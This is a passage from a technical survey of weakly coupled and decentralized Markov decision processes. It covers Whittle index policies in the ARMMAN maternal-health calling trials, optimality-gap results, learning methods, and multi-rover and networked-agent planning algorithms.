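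The call is therefore worth $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 3.57 \approx 0.96$, which is her index. For B, $D$ is only 1.10 because she soon returns to listening anyway, so her index is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 1.10 \approx 0.40$. The health worker should call A because her index is higher.

When a mother is listening, her index is much lower. When $\lambda$ is this low, she is worth calling whenever she stops listening, so $D$ must include the penalty $\lambda$ for that call. For A, $D = 1 + \lambda + 0.9\,(0.90 - 0.40)\,D$ and $\lambda = 0.9 \times 0.05 \times D$, which give an index of about 0.09. The same calculation for B gives about 0.08. The full order of priority is A when not listening, B when not listening, A when listening and B when listening.

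Mate and colleagues simulated a population with both of these types. Choosing the calls with the largest effect on the next week did worse than choosing at random, while the index policy did well throughout.

### When the index exists

The index is well defined only if the arm is indexable, meaning that raising the price moves each state from "act" to "do not act" once and never back. An arm with two states and two actions is always indexable, because raising the price by some amount never increases the benefit of acting by that much.

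With more states, indexability can fail. Suppose a clinic can give a patient a single dose now, worth 6, or wait and start a two-dose course next week, worth 10. Each dose uses one unit of the resource, and we ignore discounting. At a price of 3 per unit, waiting is worth $10 - 6 = 4$ and a dose now is worth $6 - 3 = 3$, so the clinic should wait. At a price of 5, waiting is worth 0 and a dose now is worth 1, so the clinic should act now. At a price of 7, it should do neither. A higher price can make acting now the better choice because waiting leads to heavier use of the resource, so no single number describes the patient's priority.

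Even when every index exists, the index policy is not always optimal. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that finding an optimal policy for restless bandits is PSPACE-hard. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* notes, however, that the work of computing the indices grows only linearly with the number of arms.

### The field study

ARMMAN did not know the four probabilities for any new mother, and a mother may stop listening within weeks, before there is enough data to estimate them from her own behaviour. Mate and colleagues therefore used records of 4,238 earlier participants. They sorted these mothers into 40 groups by how their listening changed without calls, and pooled each group's data to estimate the effect of a call. A separate model assigned new mothers to groups from details such as age, education and income. With 40 groups and two states per group, the charity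 could compute all 80 index values once and look them up every week.

The study began in April 2021 and lasted seven weeks. Mate and colleagues divided 23,003 mothers at random into three groups. In one, health workers called the mothers with the highest indices. In another, they made the same number of calls in order of enrolment. The charity initiated no calls to the third group, but mothers in all three groups could request one.

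The outcome was the cumulative drop in engagement. For each week, the researchers counted how many fewer mothers were listening than at the start, then added up these weekly drops.

| | Index policy | Order of enrolment | No added calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers | 7,668 | 7,668 | 7,667 |
| Added calls per week, on average | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| Cumulative drop | 1,322 | 1,843 | 1,944 |

The index policy reduced the drop by 32.0 percent compared with no added calls (p = 0.044). Calling in order of enrolment reduced it by 5.2 percent, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.74). Each group received about 1,575 calls, so the index policy added 0.39 weeks of listening per call and the fixed order added 0.06.

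The direct comparison between the index policy and the fixed order is less certain. The index policy's drop was 28.3 percent smaller, but the p-value was 0.098, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The fixed order was also a weak baseline. In the first week, 36 percent of its calls went to mothers who were already listening, compared with none of the index policy's calls. The study did not test a simpler rule, such as calling only mothers who have stopped listening, which might have achieved part of the same gain.

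### Deployment and later trials

The charity began using the system, called SAHELI, in April 2022. By the end of the project in 2025, it had served more than 350,000 mothers, according to Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) in *Decisions and Deployment*.

A later trial compared two ways of learning the probabilities. The two-stage method trains a neural network to predict them accurately and then computes the indices. Decision-focused learning trains the same network on how well the resulting indices choose whom to call, which it estimates from past records, so a prediction error matters only if it changes who gets a call.

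The trial had three groups of 3,000 mothers. For six weeks, health workers made 300 calls a week in each of two groups and none in the third, which had a cumulative drop of 1,765. Decision-focused learning prevented 560 of these drops, or about 31 percent, and the two-stage method prevented 181, or about 10 percent. The trial supports decision-focused learning but makes the size of the benefit from index policies less certain, because the 2021 system also estimated the probabilities first and computed indices afterwards, yet its reduction was three times as large as the two-stage method's here. The two studies differed in prediction models and the share of mothers called, so the results are not directly comparable.

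Listening to a message is useful only if it affects health, so Verma and colleagues report another study, with 34,453 mothers. It compared mothers who got calls under decision-focused learning with mothers in a control group whom the algorithm would have chosen to call. Interviewers who did not know which group each mother was in tried to reach 3,024 of these mothers three months after their due dates and completed 1,554 interviews.

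| Question | Control score | Score with calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets? | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets? | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth? | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

Verma and colleagues describe all three improvements as significant, although the result for iron does not meet the 0.05 threshold. The survey also covered other health topics, and with many questions, a few low p-values can occur by chance. The results are still encouraging for the calls, but they provide little evidence about the restless bandit, because nobody in the comparison group got calls chosen by another rule.

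### Do mothers affect one another?

The model assumes that a call to one mother does not affect any other mother. Mate and colleagues did not test this assumption, and it may not hold because health workers enrol mothers at hospitals and on door-to-door visits, so some participants probably know each other and may discuss the messages.

A modest influence between friends can change who should get a call. Suppose mother B has two friends like mother A, neither of whom is listening, and a call to B raises each friend's chance of listening next week by 0.1. Each friend adds $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 3.57 \approx 0.32$ to the value of calling B, raising it from 0.40 to 1.04. B should now get a call before A if A has no such friends. B's correct priority also changes whenever her friends start or stop listening, so no index based on her state alone can be correct.

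With such influences, the problem has both coupled transitions and a budget, so adding a penalty for each call no longer splits it into one problem per mother. Some planning methods account for neighbours' states, but they have worked at a much smaller scale. The largest network in the epidemic problem of Robbel and colleagues, described earlier, had 50 nodes, while the index policy in the ARMMAN study ranked 7,668 mothers.

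If mothers who got calls encouraged friends in the control group, the trials would understate the benefit of the calls. A difference between the groups therefore does not show that the mothers are independent of each other. One way to test independence would be to call a different share of mothers in each neighbourhood and compare those who got no call across neighbourhoods.

A shared event, such as a telephone outage, affects many mothers at once even if none influences another. Zhang's model of shared signals, described in the last section, can represent such an event.

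*Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* also assumes that each patient's state evolves independently of the others. This is plausible for a care-management programme, in which nurses and social workers support individual patients, but less so for the paper's other example, COVID-19 vaccination, if the vaccine reduces transmission.

The paper also relaxes the standard restless bandit's assumption that an action lasts for one step. A patient who joins a care programme may occupy a place for months, so admitting one patient now can exclude another later. The resulting policy is still an index policy. It admits patients whose long-term benefit, adjusted for this effect, exceeds a threshold. At the longest horizon tested in simulations based on United States Medicare and Medicaid data, it produced over 1,500 more days at home per year per 1,000 patients than a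 short-sighted policy.

### Why a larger system can be easier

Each additional arm makes the exact problem harder to solve. But as the number of arms grows, a good approximate policy usually gets closer to the optimal average reward per arm, because the proportion of arms in each state becomes more predictable.

Suppose each of $N$ mothers has an even chance of having stopped listening this week, and the charity can make $N/2$ calls. If the limit had to hold only on average, the charity could call every mother who had stopped. With a strict limit, it cannot reach them all in a week when more than half have stopped. On average, it misses about 2 of 100 mothers (2 percent), or about 20 of 10,000 (0.2 percent). The number missed grows as $\sqrt{N}$, so the loss per mother shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

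Now suppose the charity can make $0.6N$ calls and uses any spare ones on mothers who are still listening, for whom a call is less valuable. With 100 mothers, if 55 have stopped, there are 5 spare calls, and if 45 have stopped, there are 15. These fluctuations don't change the average value, because the gain in one week offsets the shortfall in the other. The charity loses value only if more than 60 mothers have stopped, and 60 is two standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 mothers, the threshold of 6,000 is twenty standard deviations above the mean. The expected loss per mother therefore shrinks exponentially in $N$.

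The second case has a neutral state, in which some arms get the action and others do not. This state absorbs random fluctuations in the rest of the population. The usual non-degeneracy condition for restless bandits requires such a state.

In the first case, no policy could have reached every mother who had stopped, so the loss comes from the bound, not the charity's decisions. The optimality gap is the difference in reward per arm between the best policy and the one in use. Since nobody can compute the best policy for a large system, proofs usually compare a policy with the relaxed bound, which can make the policy look worse than it is. For restless bandits with a fixed number of steps, Hong and colleagues cite a recent proof by Yan, Wang and Ying that the gap can be as small as order $1/N$, up to logarithmic factors, without assuming non-degeneracy.

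### From Whittle's conjecture to a gap of order 1/N

These examples take the number of mothers in each state as given. Over a long period, this week's calls also affect how many mothers are in each state next week, and a policy has to keep the population near the proportions in the relaxed solution. Much of the research since 1988 concerns when a policy does this. Most of it uses the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum.

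Whittle conjectured that if the arms are indexable, the index policy's gap tends to zero as their number grows. Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov (2026) recount in *Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* that Weber and Weiss found a counterexample in 1990, but also proved the conjecture under a further condition. As the number of arms grows, random fluctuations fade and the proportions of arms in each state follow a nearly deterministic path. The condition is that this path leads to the same point, called a global attractor, from every start. Without such a point, the proportions might, for example, keep cycling, and adding arms would not remove the gap.

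A global attractor is hard to verify, so researchers looked for ways to do without one. In 2016, Verloop introduced priority rules based on a linear program. These rules do not require indexability but still require the attractor. Gast, Gaujal and Yan later showed that the gap of such rules is exponentially small if the problem is also non-degenerate. In 2023, Hong and colleagues removed the attractor condition, but with a larger gap, of order $1/\sqrt{N}$.

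Their two-set policy of 2024 recovered the exponential rate. It finds a large set of arms whose proportions are close to the ideal ones and controls this set with a rule that keeps them close. Some of the remaining arms follow the relaxed solution, which gradually brings their proportions closer to the ideal until they can join the large set. The policy requires small deviations from the ideal proportions to die out (local stability), but it doesn't require a global attractor.

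Problems with several budgets are harder because a single order of priority cannot balance the budgets. An arm might use little of one resource and much of another, and the amounts can change with its state. Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov constructed policies for such problems and proved under weak conditions that the gap tends to zero, but they did not establish how fast. In September 2026, Hong and colleagues proved a gap of order $1/N$ by extending the two-set policy. At each step, a system of linear equations gives the ideal number of arms for each combination of state and action. The policy rounds these numbers down and gives the leftover arms the action that uses no resources.

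The $1/N$ comes from rounding. With five states and three actions, rounding affects at most ten arms, however many there are. That is at most 1 percent of 1,000 arms and 0.1 percent of 10,000.

All of these rates are for identical arms. If every arm is different, there are no common ideal proportions to steer towards. The ID policy, a 2025 method, achieves the best general rate for differing arms with several budgets, which is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. It puts the arms in a fixed order and lets as many as possible follow their own relaxed solutions. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* proves the same rate for a policy that plans a few steps ahead with a linear program, takes one step and plans again. Planning five steps ahead was enough to outperform the ID policy in all the paper's simulations. The paper also extends its guarantee to general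 weakly coupled MDPs, but Hong and colleagues point out that this extension relies on an unproved conjecture that the planning horizon does not have to grow with the number of arms.

| Long-run average reward | Arms | Budgets | Gap | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Weiss, 1990 | identical | one | tends to zero | indexability, global attractor |
| Gast, Gaujal and Yan, 2023–24 | identical | one | exponentially small | global attractor, non-degeneracy |
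| Two-set policy, 2024 | identical | one | exponentially small | non-degeneracy, local stability |
| ID policy, 2025 | may differ | several | order $1/\sqrt{N}$ | each arm soon forgets its starting state |
| Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov, 2026 | identical | several | tends to zero | a suitable policy for a single arm |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | identical | several | order $1/N$ | non-degeneracy, local stability |

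The mothers in the ARMMAN study formed 40 groups with identical probabilities within each group, so the study falls between the two kinds of population. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* analyses groups of this kind over a fixed number of steps. It gives a policy whose probability of missing the optimum by more than any fixed margin falls exponentially as the groups grow, even without non-degeneracy. The average gap can shrink more slowly. In the first example above, the average loss shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, although the chance of missing more than 1 percent of the mothers falls exponentially.

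### Learning when the model is unknown

These guarantees assume that the decision maker knows the transition probabilities. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* presents a method that learns to act without them. Small learners estimate each component's Q-function at several values of the Lagrange multiplier. Each value gives an upper bound on the joint Q-function, and the method keeps the lowest. A main learner estimates the joint Q-function directly. The tabular version lowers any estimate that exceeds the bound, while the neural-network version adds a penalty to the training loss when an estimate exceeds it.

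The small learners need much less experience. Three components with three states and two actions each have $3^3 \times 2^3 = 216$ joint state-action pairs. If the components move through their states together and always take the same action as each other, the system visits only six of these pairs. Each component has still taken both actions in all its states, so the small learners can begin to estimate a bound for all 216.

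The table version converges to the true Q-function if it keeps visiting every joint state-action pair. The bound speeds up learning but does not shrink the table, so larger problems need the neural network. The paper tests the table version on a charging station with three places for electric cars. It tests the network version on matching advertisements to six advertisers and on dividing production among ten products, which has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ joint actions. The method had the highest average reward in all three problems, but at the charging station its lead over a learner that acted directly on the priced solution was small by the end of training. Each result is an average of only five runs.

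These experiments do not show how much data a learner needs as the number of components grows. *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* answers this for a learner that can use a simulator. The learner draws $n$ next states for every state and action of every arm, estimates the probabilities and applies the ID policy as if the estimates were exact. If each arm has $S$ states and $A$ actions, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ the gap is at most

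$$C_1 \sqrt{S + \log(SAN/\eta)}\,\frac{N}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $N$ or $n$. The first term comes from errors in the estimates, and the second is the gap that the ID policy has even with a perfect model.

Keeping the first term constant requires $n$ to grow roughly as $N^2$. Since every arm needs its own samples, the total grows roughly as $N^3$, so twice as many arms need about eight times as much data. This is far less than the exponential amount needed to learn the system as one large MDP. If the arms are identical, one set of samples serves all of them, and the total grows roughly as $N^2$.

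The factor $N$ in the bound is at least partly avoidable, so even this growth may overstate the difficulty. For identical arms, the same paper divides the population into small blocks, each with its own share of the budget. If $n$ grows with $N^2$, the bound for the undivided system does not shrink as arms are added, but blocks whose size grows only with $\log N$ have a gap of order $1/N$, up to logarithmic factors.

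The simulator is a strong assumption for a programme like ARMMAN's. It lets the learner try any action in any state any number of times, whereas the charity had only a short record for each mother, and those records included very few calls. Pooling mothers into groups helped, but a few of the 40 groups still had no usable data on the effect of a call, so Mate and colleagues filled in the missing transition probabilities with a heuristic.

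## Two rovers with a shared goal: separate transitions and a joint reward

Patients who compete for a health worker's calls share a budget, but each earns a separate reward. Two rovers exploring Mars can instead have separate resources but a joint reward, because the data one collects can change the value of the other's data. Photographs of a rock from two sides can be combined into a 3D model, so they are worth more together than separately. Two runs of the same experiment are worth less together than separately, because the second mostly repeats the first.

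*Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) studies two rovers that each have their own area to explore and can both visit a few sites on the border. They receive a plan from ground control and then cannot communicate until the next contact. Tasks take an uncertain amount of time, so a rover may have to skip some sites. The rovers are coupled in the same way as the machines in version C of the two-machine example, but they act over many steps and cannot see each other.

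### What is separate and what is joint

The rovers' transitions are independent, as in a weakly coupled MDP. Becker and colleagues also allow external features, such as the weather, that affect the rovers but that the rovers cannot affect.

Observation independence means that what a rover observes depends only on its own local state, action and next local state:

$$P(o_i \mid s,a,s',o_{-i}) = O_i(o_i \mid s_i,a_i,s_i'),$$

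where $o_{-i}$ stands for the other rovers' observations. A rover therefore cannot leave a mark on a rock for another to find. Each rover does see its own local state completely.

The joint reward is a list of terms. Term $k$ names a group of agents $G_k$, an event $E_k^i$ for each agent in the group, and an amount $c_k$ that the team receives if all these events occur. An event might be "rover 1 collects data at site 4". It can occur at most once, and the events in a term can occur at different times, so the joint reward depends on what the rovers have done over the whole mission. If $V_i(\pi_i)$ is the value of rover $i$'s local rewards under policy $\pi_i$, the team's value is

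$$\sum_i V_i(\pi_i) + \sum_k c_k \prod_{i \in G_k} P(E_k^i \mid \pi_i).$$

The probabilities multiply because the rovers move independently. In an example with three rovers, Becker and colleagues have three sites that two rovers can each visit:

| Site | Value of one visit | Value of two visits | Joint reward $c_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | −4 |

Unlike a resource limit, a joint reward doesn't rule out any combination of actions. Two rovers may both collect data at site 4, although the second visit adds no reward. *Reachability-Certified Subteam Decomposition for Locally Interacting Multi-Agent MDPs* (2026) points out that if either a resource limit or a joint reward links two subteams, the argument for solving them separately no longer holds.

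### Why the problem is still hard

In a smaller example, each of two rovers starts with a drive that is equally likely to be quick or slow. It then has time either for a private site or for a site that both can photograph. These are the local rewards:

| | Private site | Shared site after a quick drive | Shared site after a slow drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Rover 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

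If both rovers photograph the shared site, the team earns another 8. After a slow drive, rover 1 gives up a reward of 6 by going there, so the trip is worthwhile only if the probability that rover 2 also goes is above 0.75. After a quick drive, rover 1 gives up only 2, and the threshold is 0.25. Rover 1 cannot see whether rover 2's drive was quick or slow, so this probability depends on what rover 2 would do in each case. Rover 1's best action in a single state therefore depends on rover 2's whole policy, which in turn depends on rover 1's policy.

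The general form of this problem is a decentralized MDP, in which the agents' observations together determine the state but each agent sees only its own. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that solving one is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, and the hardest of them provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. One source of difficulty is that an agent's past observations can contain clues about the others, so its policy may need an action for every possible history. With ten possible observations, there are ten billion histories of ten steps.

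When transitions and observations are independent, a rover's history holds no such clues, so the rover can choose its action from its current local state alone. A policy for a rover with 50 local states is then a list of 50 actions, one for each state. Becker and colleagues show that deciding whether some joint policy reaches a given value is NP-complete in this case. A proposed pair of policies can be checked in polynomial time, but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds a pair that reaches the value on every instance where one exists.

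The proof of hardness uses a problem with only one real decision. Two agents each see a random number and choose an action, and the cost depends on both numbers and both actions. The problem is therefore hard even without a long horizon. However, the proof needs a separate joint reward term for every combination of numbers and actions. It does not establish hardness for problems with far fewer terms, such as one where two rovers share three sites. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) also presents tractable algorithms for some problems in which the agents work towards goal states.

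### The coverage set algorithm

The algorithm of Becker and colleagues exploits the small number of joint reward terms. In the example, rover 2's policy affects rover 1's choice of policy only through $x$, the probability that rover 2 photographs the shared site. Given $x$, rover 1 can add $8x$ to its own reward for photographing the site and solve an ordinary MDP. If a policy for rover 1 has local value $V$ and leads it to photograph the site with probability $p$, the policy is worth $V + 8px$, which is a straight line in $x$.

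| When rover 1 visits the shared site | Local value | $p$ | Value given $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 0 | $6$ |
| After a quick drive | 5 | 0.5 | $5 + 4x$ |
| After a slow drive | 3 | 0.5 | $3 + 4x$ |
| Always | 2 | 1 | $2 + 8x$ |

A realistic rover has far too many policies to list. The algorithm finds the useful ones by solving rover 1's MDP at a few values of $x$:

1. At $x = 0$ the best policy is "never", and at $x = 1$ it is "always".
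2. The lines for these two policies cross at $x = 0.5$, where both are worth 6. Solving the MDP there gives a better policy, "after a quick drive", which is worth 7.
3. The new line crosses the other two at $x = 0.25$ and $x = 0.75$. Solving the MDP at these points gives nothing better, so the search ends.

The search can stop because a policy that is best at two values of $x$ is also best at every value between them. The value of the best policy is a piecewise linear, convex function of $x$. One of three policies is best at each $x$, and these three form the coverage set. "After a slow drive" is never the best choice, whatever rover 2 does.

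The last step finds rover 2's best reply to each policy in the set and compares the totals.

| Rover 1 | Rover 2's best reply | Team value |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | $6 + 6 = 12$ |
| After a quick drive | After a quick drive | $5 + 5.5 + 8 \times 0.25 = 12.5$ |
| Always | Always | $2 + 3 + 8 = 13$ |

The best plan is for both rovers to always visit the shared site. But in every row, each rover's policy is a best reply to the other's, so a method that improves one rover's policy at a time can stop at 12 or 12.5.

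Like the multiplier in Lagrangian relaxation, the extra reward $8x$ lets each component be solved separately. But the Lagrangian bound is convex in the multiplier, so a simple search finds the best multiplier. Here, each of the extra rewards 0, 4 and 8 is consistent with the policies it leads to, and we can find the best only by comparing the total rewards.

With several joint reward terms, rover 1 needs one probability for each term. Each policy's value, as a function of these probabilities, is then a plane, or a hyperplane if there are more than two terms. The algorithm checks the points where these planes meet, and the number of points can grow exponentially with the number of terms.

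Adding agents does not necessarily add dimensions. An agent can treat all the others as one, using the probability that they all do their part in a term, and it can ignore terms in which it has no part. The algorithm can skip the coverage sets of some agents, as long as no two of them share a term. It must still search through combinations of policies from the remaining agents' coverage sets, and this search becomes the slowest step in large teams.

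### From hours to seconds

Becker and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 random problems with two rovers and five sites each. A rover had 50 local states and in each could collect data or skip the site, so it had up to $2^{50}$ policies, or about $10^{15}$. They tried to solve each problem with two, three and four shared sites, and gave up if the coverage set exceeded 600 policies.

| Shared sites | Problems solved | Average coverage set when solved |
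|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 59 |
| 3 | 79% | 217 |
| 4 | 76% | 230 |

So only a tiny fraction of the possible policies mattered in most of these cases, although the averages leave out the hardest problems. With four shared sites, solution times ranged from about 1.5 seconds to about four hours.

Most of that time went into proving that the coverage set was complete. The first joint policy was within 10 percent of the optimum in nearly every problem. After checking 1,000 intersection points, the algorithm had found the optimum in 88 percent of the problems with four shared sites and was within 1 percent in the rest. A complete run checked 18 million points on average. Stopping early would usually have lost little value, but the algorithm could not compute how far its current policy was from the optimum.

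Petrik and Zilberstein (2009), in *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning*, provide such a measure. Let $x(s,a)$ now be the probability that rover 1 visits local state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $y$ contain the same probabilities for rover 2. The problem becomes

$$\text{maximise } r_1^{\top}x + x^{\top}Ry + r_2^{\top}y \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_1x = \alpha_1,\; A_2y = \alpha_2,\; x,y \ge 0.$$

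The vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$ contain the local rewards, and the matrix $R$ contains the joint rewards. The constraints keep each rover's visit probabilities consistent with its starting state and transitions. No constraint involves both rovers, because their transitions are independent. The program is bilinear, so it becomes linear once either $x$ or $y$ is fixed.

The method uses the convexity of the best-reply value to bound the error. In the example, rover 1's best value is 6 if rover 2 never visits the shared site and 10 if it always does. A convex function lies on or below the straight line between two of its points, so the value at probability 0.5 is at most 8. The two known policies guarantee 6 there, leaving a gap of 2. Solving the MDP at 0.5 gives 7 and reduces the largest gap to 0.5, at probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. After three solutions, the best joint policy that uses one of rover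 1's known policies is at most 0.5 below the optimum. The method always tests the point with the largest gap next, and it can skip regions where the upper bound is below the value of the best plan found so far.

It also reduces the number of dimensions automatically. In Petrik and Zilberstein's test problems, $y$ had 180 entries, one for each combination of six sites, fifteen time units and two actions. The joint reward depended only on whether a rover had done the experiment at each of five shared sites, not on when, so five numbers were enough. Becker and colleagues had made the same reduction by defining events by hand.

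With four shared sites, the new method solved all 200 test problems in less than a second on average. Petrik and Zilberstein describe this as about 10,000 times faster than the coverage set algorithm, but they did not run the two side by side. Their figure is close to the ratio between the older algorithm's slowest successful run and the new method's average, and those times come from different computers and slightly different problems. The exact factor is uncertain, but the improvement is clearly large, since the older algorithm had failed on about a quarter of its problems. A standard commercial solver that did not exploit the small number of interactions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

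The worst-case effort still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The bilinear form also requires two agents, or a team that splits into two groups with joint rewards only between pairs of agents from different groups. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, in *Producing Efficient Error-bounded Solutions for Transition Independent Decentralized MDPs*, later developed other algorithms with error bounds for this class of problems.

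### Agents that can see each other

If the two rovers could report how their drives went before choosing a site, they would both go to the shared site unless both drives had been slow. The team's value would be 17 after two quick drives, 13 after one and 12 after none. The average would be 13.75, compared with 13 without communication.

The value function is still not a sum of separate functions for each rover. Additivity would require two sums to be equal, but they are $17 + 12 = 29$ and $13 + 13 = 26$. Rover 1's best action after a slow drive now depends on rover 2's state. With two agents, the joint problem can be solved as an ordinary MDP, but with many agents there are too many joint states.

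*Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)* (Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues, 2015) studies such a problem in road maintenance. Each agent is a contractor with its own list of jobs, which may run late. Simultaneous jobs on nearby roads cause extra traffic delays, for which the contractors pay a joint fine. The planner needs an exact optimum because the contractors' payment scheme depends on it.

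The return is the total reward along one particular history of states and actions. It can be split even though the optimal value cannot, because each reward term depends on only a few agents. Scharpff and colleagues store these returns in a conditional return graph for each agent. The graph follows the agent's own states over time and branches on another agent's action only where that action changes the reward. If another agent has three possible jobs and only one changes the reward, the other two share a branch.

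Their algorithm, conditional return policy search, uses the graphs in two ways. First, it adds up each agent's highest and lowest possible returns to bound the team's value. In one example, one joint action is worth between 13 and 16 and another exactly 12.5, so the search can discard the latter. Second, because each job happens only once, the algorithm plans for two contractors separately after they have finished all the jobs that could interfere with each other, without losing optimality.

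Both savings require sparse interactions. The size of a graph grows exponentially with the number of other agents in a reward term, but not with the size of the whole team. If every agent's actions interfered with every other agent's, the graphs would be about as large as the full problem and the agents would never separate. Scharpff and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the method would still work with a limited resource, which links all the agents that use it.

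The first experiments measured how much value agents lose when each sees only its own tasks. In about half of the random two-agent problems, the best decentralized policy was as good as the best policy with full observation. In 1,000 problems where the agents had to react to each other's delays, the best decentralized policy lost 33 percent of the value on average and up to 75 percent.

They then compared the search with SPUDD, the best earlier method for this problem, which stores values in decision diagrams. The test set had 1,200 problems with two to four agents and three jobs each, and a limit of 30 minutes. SPUDD failed on 63.9 percent of the problems that the new search solved, while the new search failed on 3.4 percent of those that SPUDD solved. On another set, the new search solved about a quarter of the problems with ten agents over four steps, whereas earlier methods had stopped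 at five agents. That set suits the new search particularly well because only each agent's first job could interfere with another's. Ten agents is still far fewer than the thousands of components that methods for resource limits can handle.

Interactions can also be sparse in space. In the locally interdependent MDPs of *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025), agents move a limited distance at each step and share rewards only within groups determined by their current positions. A generalized version also lets agents in the same group affect each other's transitions.

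### Rewards with diminishing returns

For larger teams, two papers from 2026 give up exact solutions and assume that the joint reward is submodular, meaning that an agent adds no more reward to a team than it would to a smaller part of that team. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drones that move independently and earn a joint reward for each distinct object they can see, so an object seen by two drones counts once. Finding the best joint action is NP-hard even for a single step.

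The method plans for one drone at a time. The first drone maximises its own coverage, and each later drone maximises what it adds to the coverage of the drones before it. Each drone's policy uses only its own state. The team still achieves at least half the reward of the best joint policy with access to every drone's state, and the computation grows polynomially with the number of drones. If the transition probabilities are unknown, a learning version falls short of half the optimum by a total that grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

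This guarantee covers redundant data but not complementary data. Suppose the bonus for two photographs in the rover example were 100 instead of 8. If rover 1 were planned first, it would go to its private site because one photograph earns no bonus, and rover 2 would then go to its own private site. The team would earn 12, while visiting the shared site together would earn 105. The sign of the joint reward makes no such difference to the coverage set algorithm. Becker and colleagues point out that a problem with half-redundant sites has a complementary mirror image with the same coverage set.

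Chen and colleagues also assume that the reward at each step depends only on what the agents are doing at that step. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026) drop this assumption in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*. In their example, drones monitor traffic, and observing a road is worth less if any drone has observed it recently, so the best action can depend on where every drone has been. Under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum for such rewards in general, even with one drone.

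A guarantee is possible if old visits matter little. Let $c_m$ be the largest fraction by which visits more than $m$ steps ago can reduce the value of a visit now. Zolfimoselo and colleagues plan for one drone at a time, with policies that depend on the drone's last $m+1$ positions, and guarantee a fraction

$$\frac{1-c_m}{2-c_m}$$

of the optimum, apart from estimation error. If the past does not matter, $c_m = 0$ and the fraction is one half, as for Chen and colleagues. In the traffic example, $c_m = e^{-\beta(m+1)}$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which information about a road goes out of date. With $\beta = 0.5$, a drone that uses only its current position has a guarantee of 28 percent, and one that also remembers its last three positions has 46 percent. More memory can never raise the guarantee above one half, and the number of histories that a policy must cover grows exponentially with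 $m$.

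## Agents whose states affect their neighbours: wireless networks, epidemics and traffic

The rovers could change the value of each other's data but not each other's states. In many networks, agents can also change their neighbours' states. For example, an infected neighbour can pass on a disease, and a green light upstream sends more cars into a queue. Qu and colleagues study how agents in such a network can learn to cooperate when the transition probabilities are unknown and each agent chooses its actions using only its own state.

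Each agent is a node in a graph. Let $N_i$ contain agent $i$ and its neighbours. Then

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_i P_i(s_i' \mid s_{N_i}, a_i), \qquad r(s,a) = \frac1n \sum_i r_i(s_i,a_i).$$

An agent's localized policy gives the probability of each of its actions in each of its own states. The aim is to find localized policies that maximise the expected discounted sum of the team's rewards. The method also works if neighbours' actions affect an agent's transitions and reward, as in the wireless example below.

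### Sending packets without collisions

In the wireless example, each agent is a user who can reach a few access points, and two users are neighbours if they share one. A new packet arrives for user $i$ with probability $p_i$ at each step and expires after $d$ steps. The user's state is a list of $d$ zeros and ones, where entry $l$ is 1 if the user holds a packet with $l$ steps left.

At each step, the user either sends the oldest packet to one access point or sends nothing. If user $i$ sends to access point $y_k$, the packet gets through with probability

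$$q_k \prod_{j \in N_i,\, j \neq i} \big(1 - \mathbf{1}[\,a_j = y_k \text{ and user } j \text{ has a packet}\,]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A single competing neighbour therefore reduces the probability to zero. The user earns 1 for each packet that gets through, and all remaining packets then move one step closer to expiry. With $d = 2$, a user who sends has these next states, where $z$ is 1 if a new packet arrives:

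| State now | Packet gets through | Packet does not get through |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, z) | (1, z) |
| (1, 0) | (0, z) | (0, z) |
| (1, 1) | (1, z) | (1, z) |

The user always loses a reward in a collision, but the collision changes the next state only in the first row, where the user can try again. In the other rows, the oldest packet would have expired anyway.

In the epidemic example, a healthy person with $m$ infected neighbours stays healthy with probability $(1-\beta)^m$, where $\beta$ depends on the protective measure the person chooses. An infected person recovers with a fixed probability. In the traffic example, each agent is a stretch of road whose state is the number of cars waiting to make each turn. Its signals release some of these cars into neighbouring roads, and its reward is minus the length of its queues.

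Unlike in weakly coupled MDPs, each agent's transitions in all three examples depend on its neighbours. The examples also have no linking constraint. Two users may choose the same access point, for instance, although neither packet then gets through. This model could represent the influence of friends on the mothers in the ARMMAN programme, but not the weekly limit on calls, which is a linking constraint.

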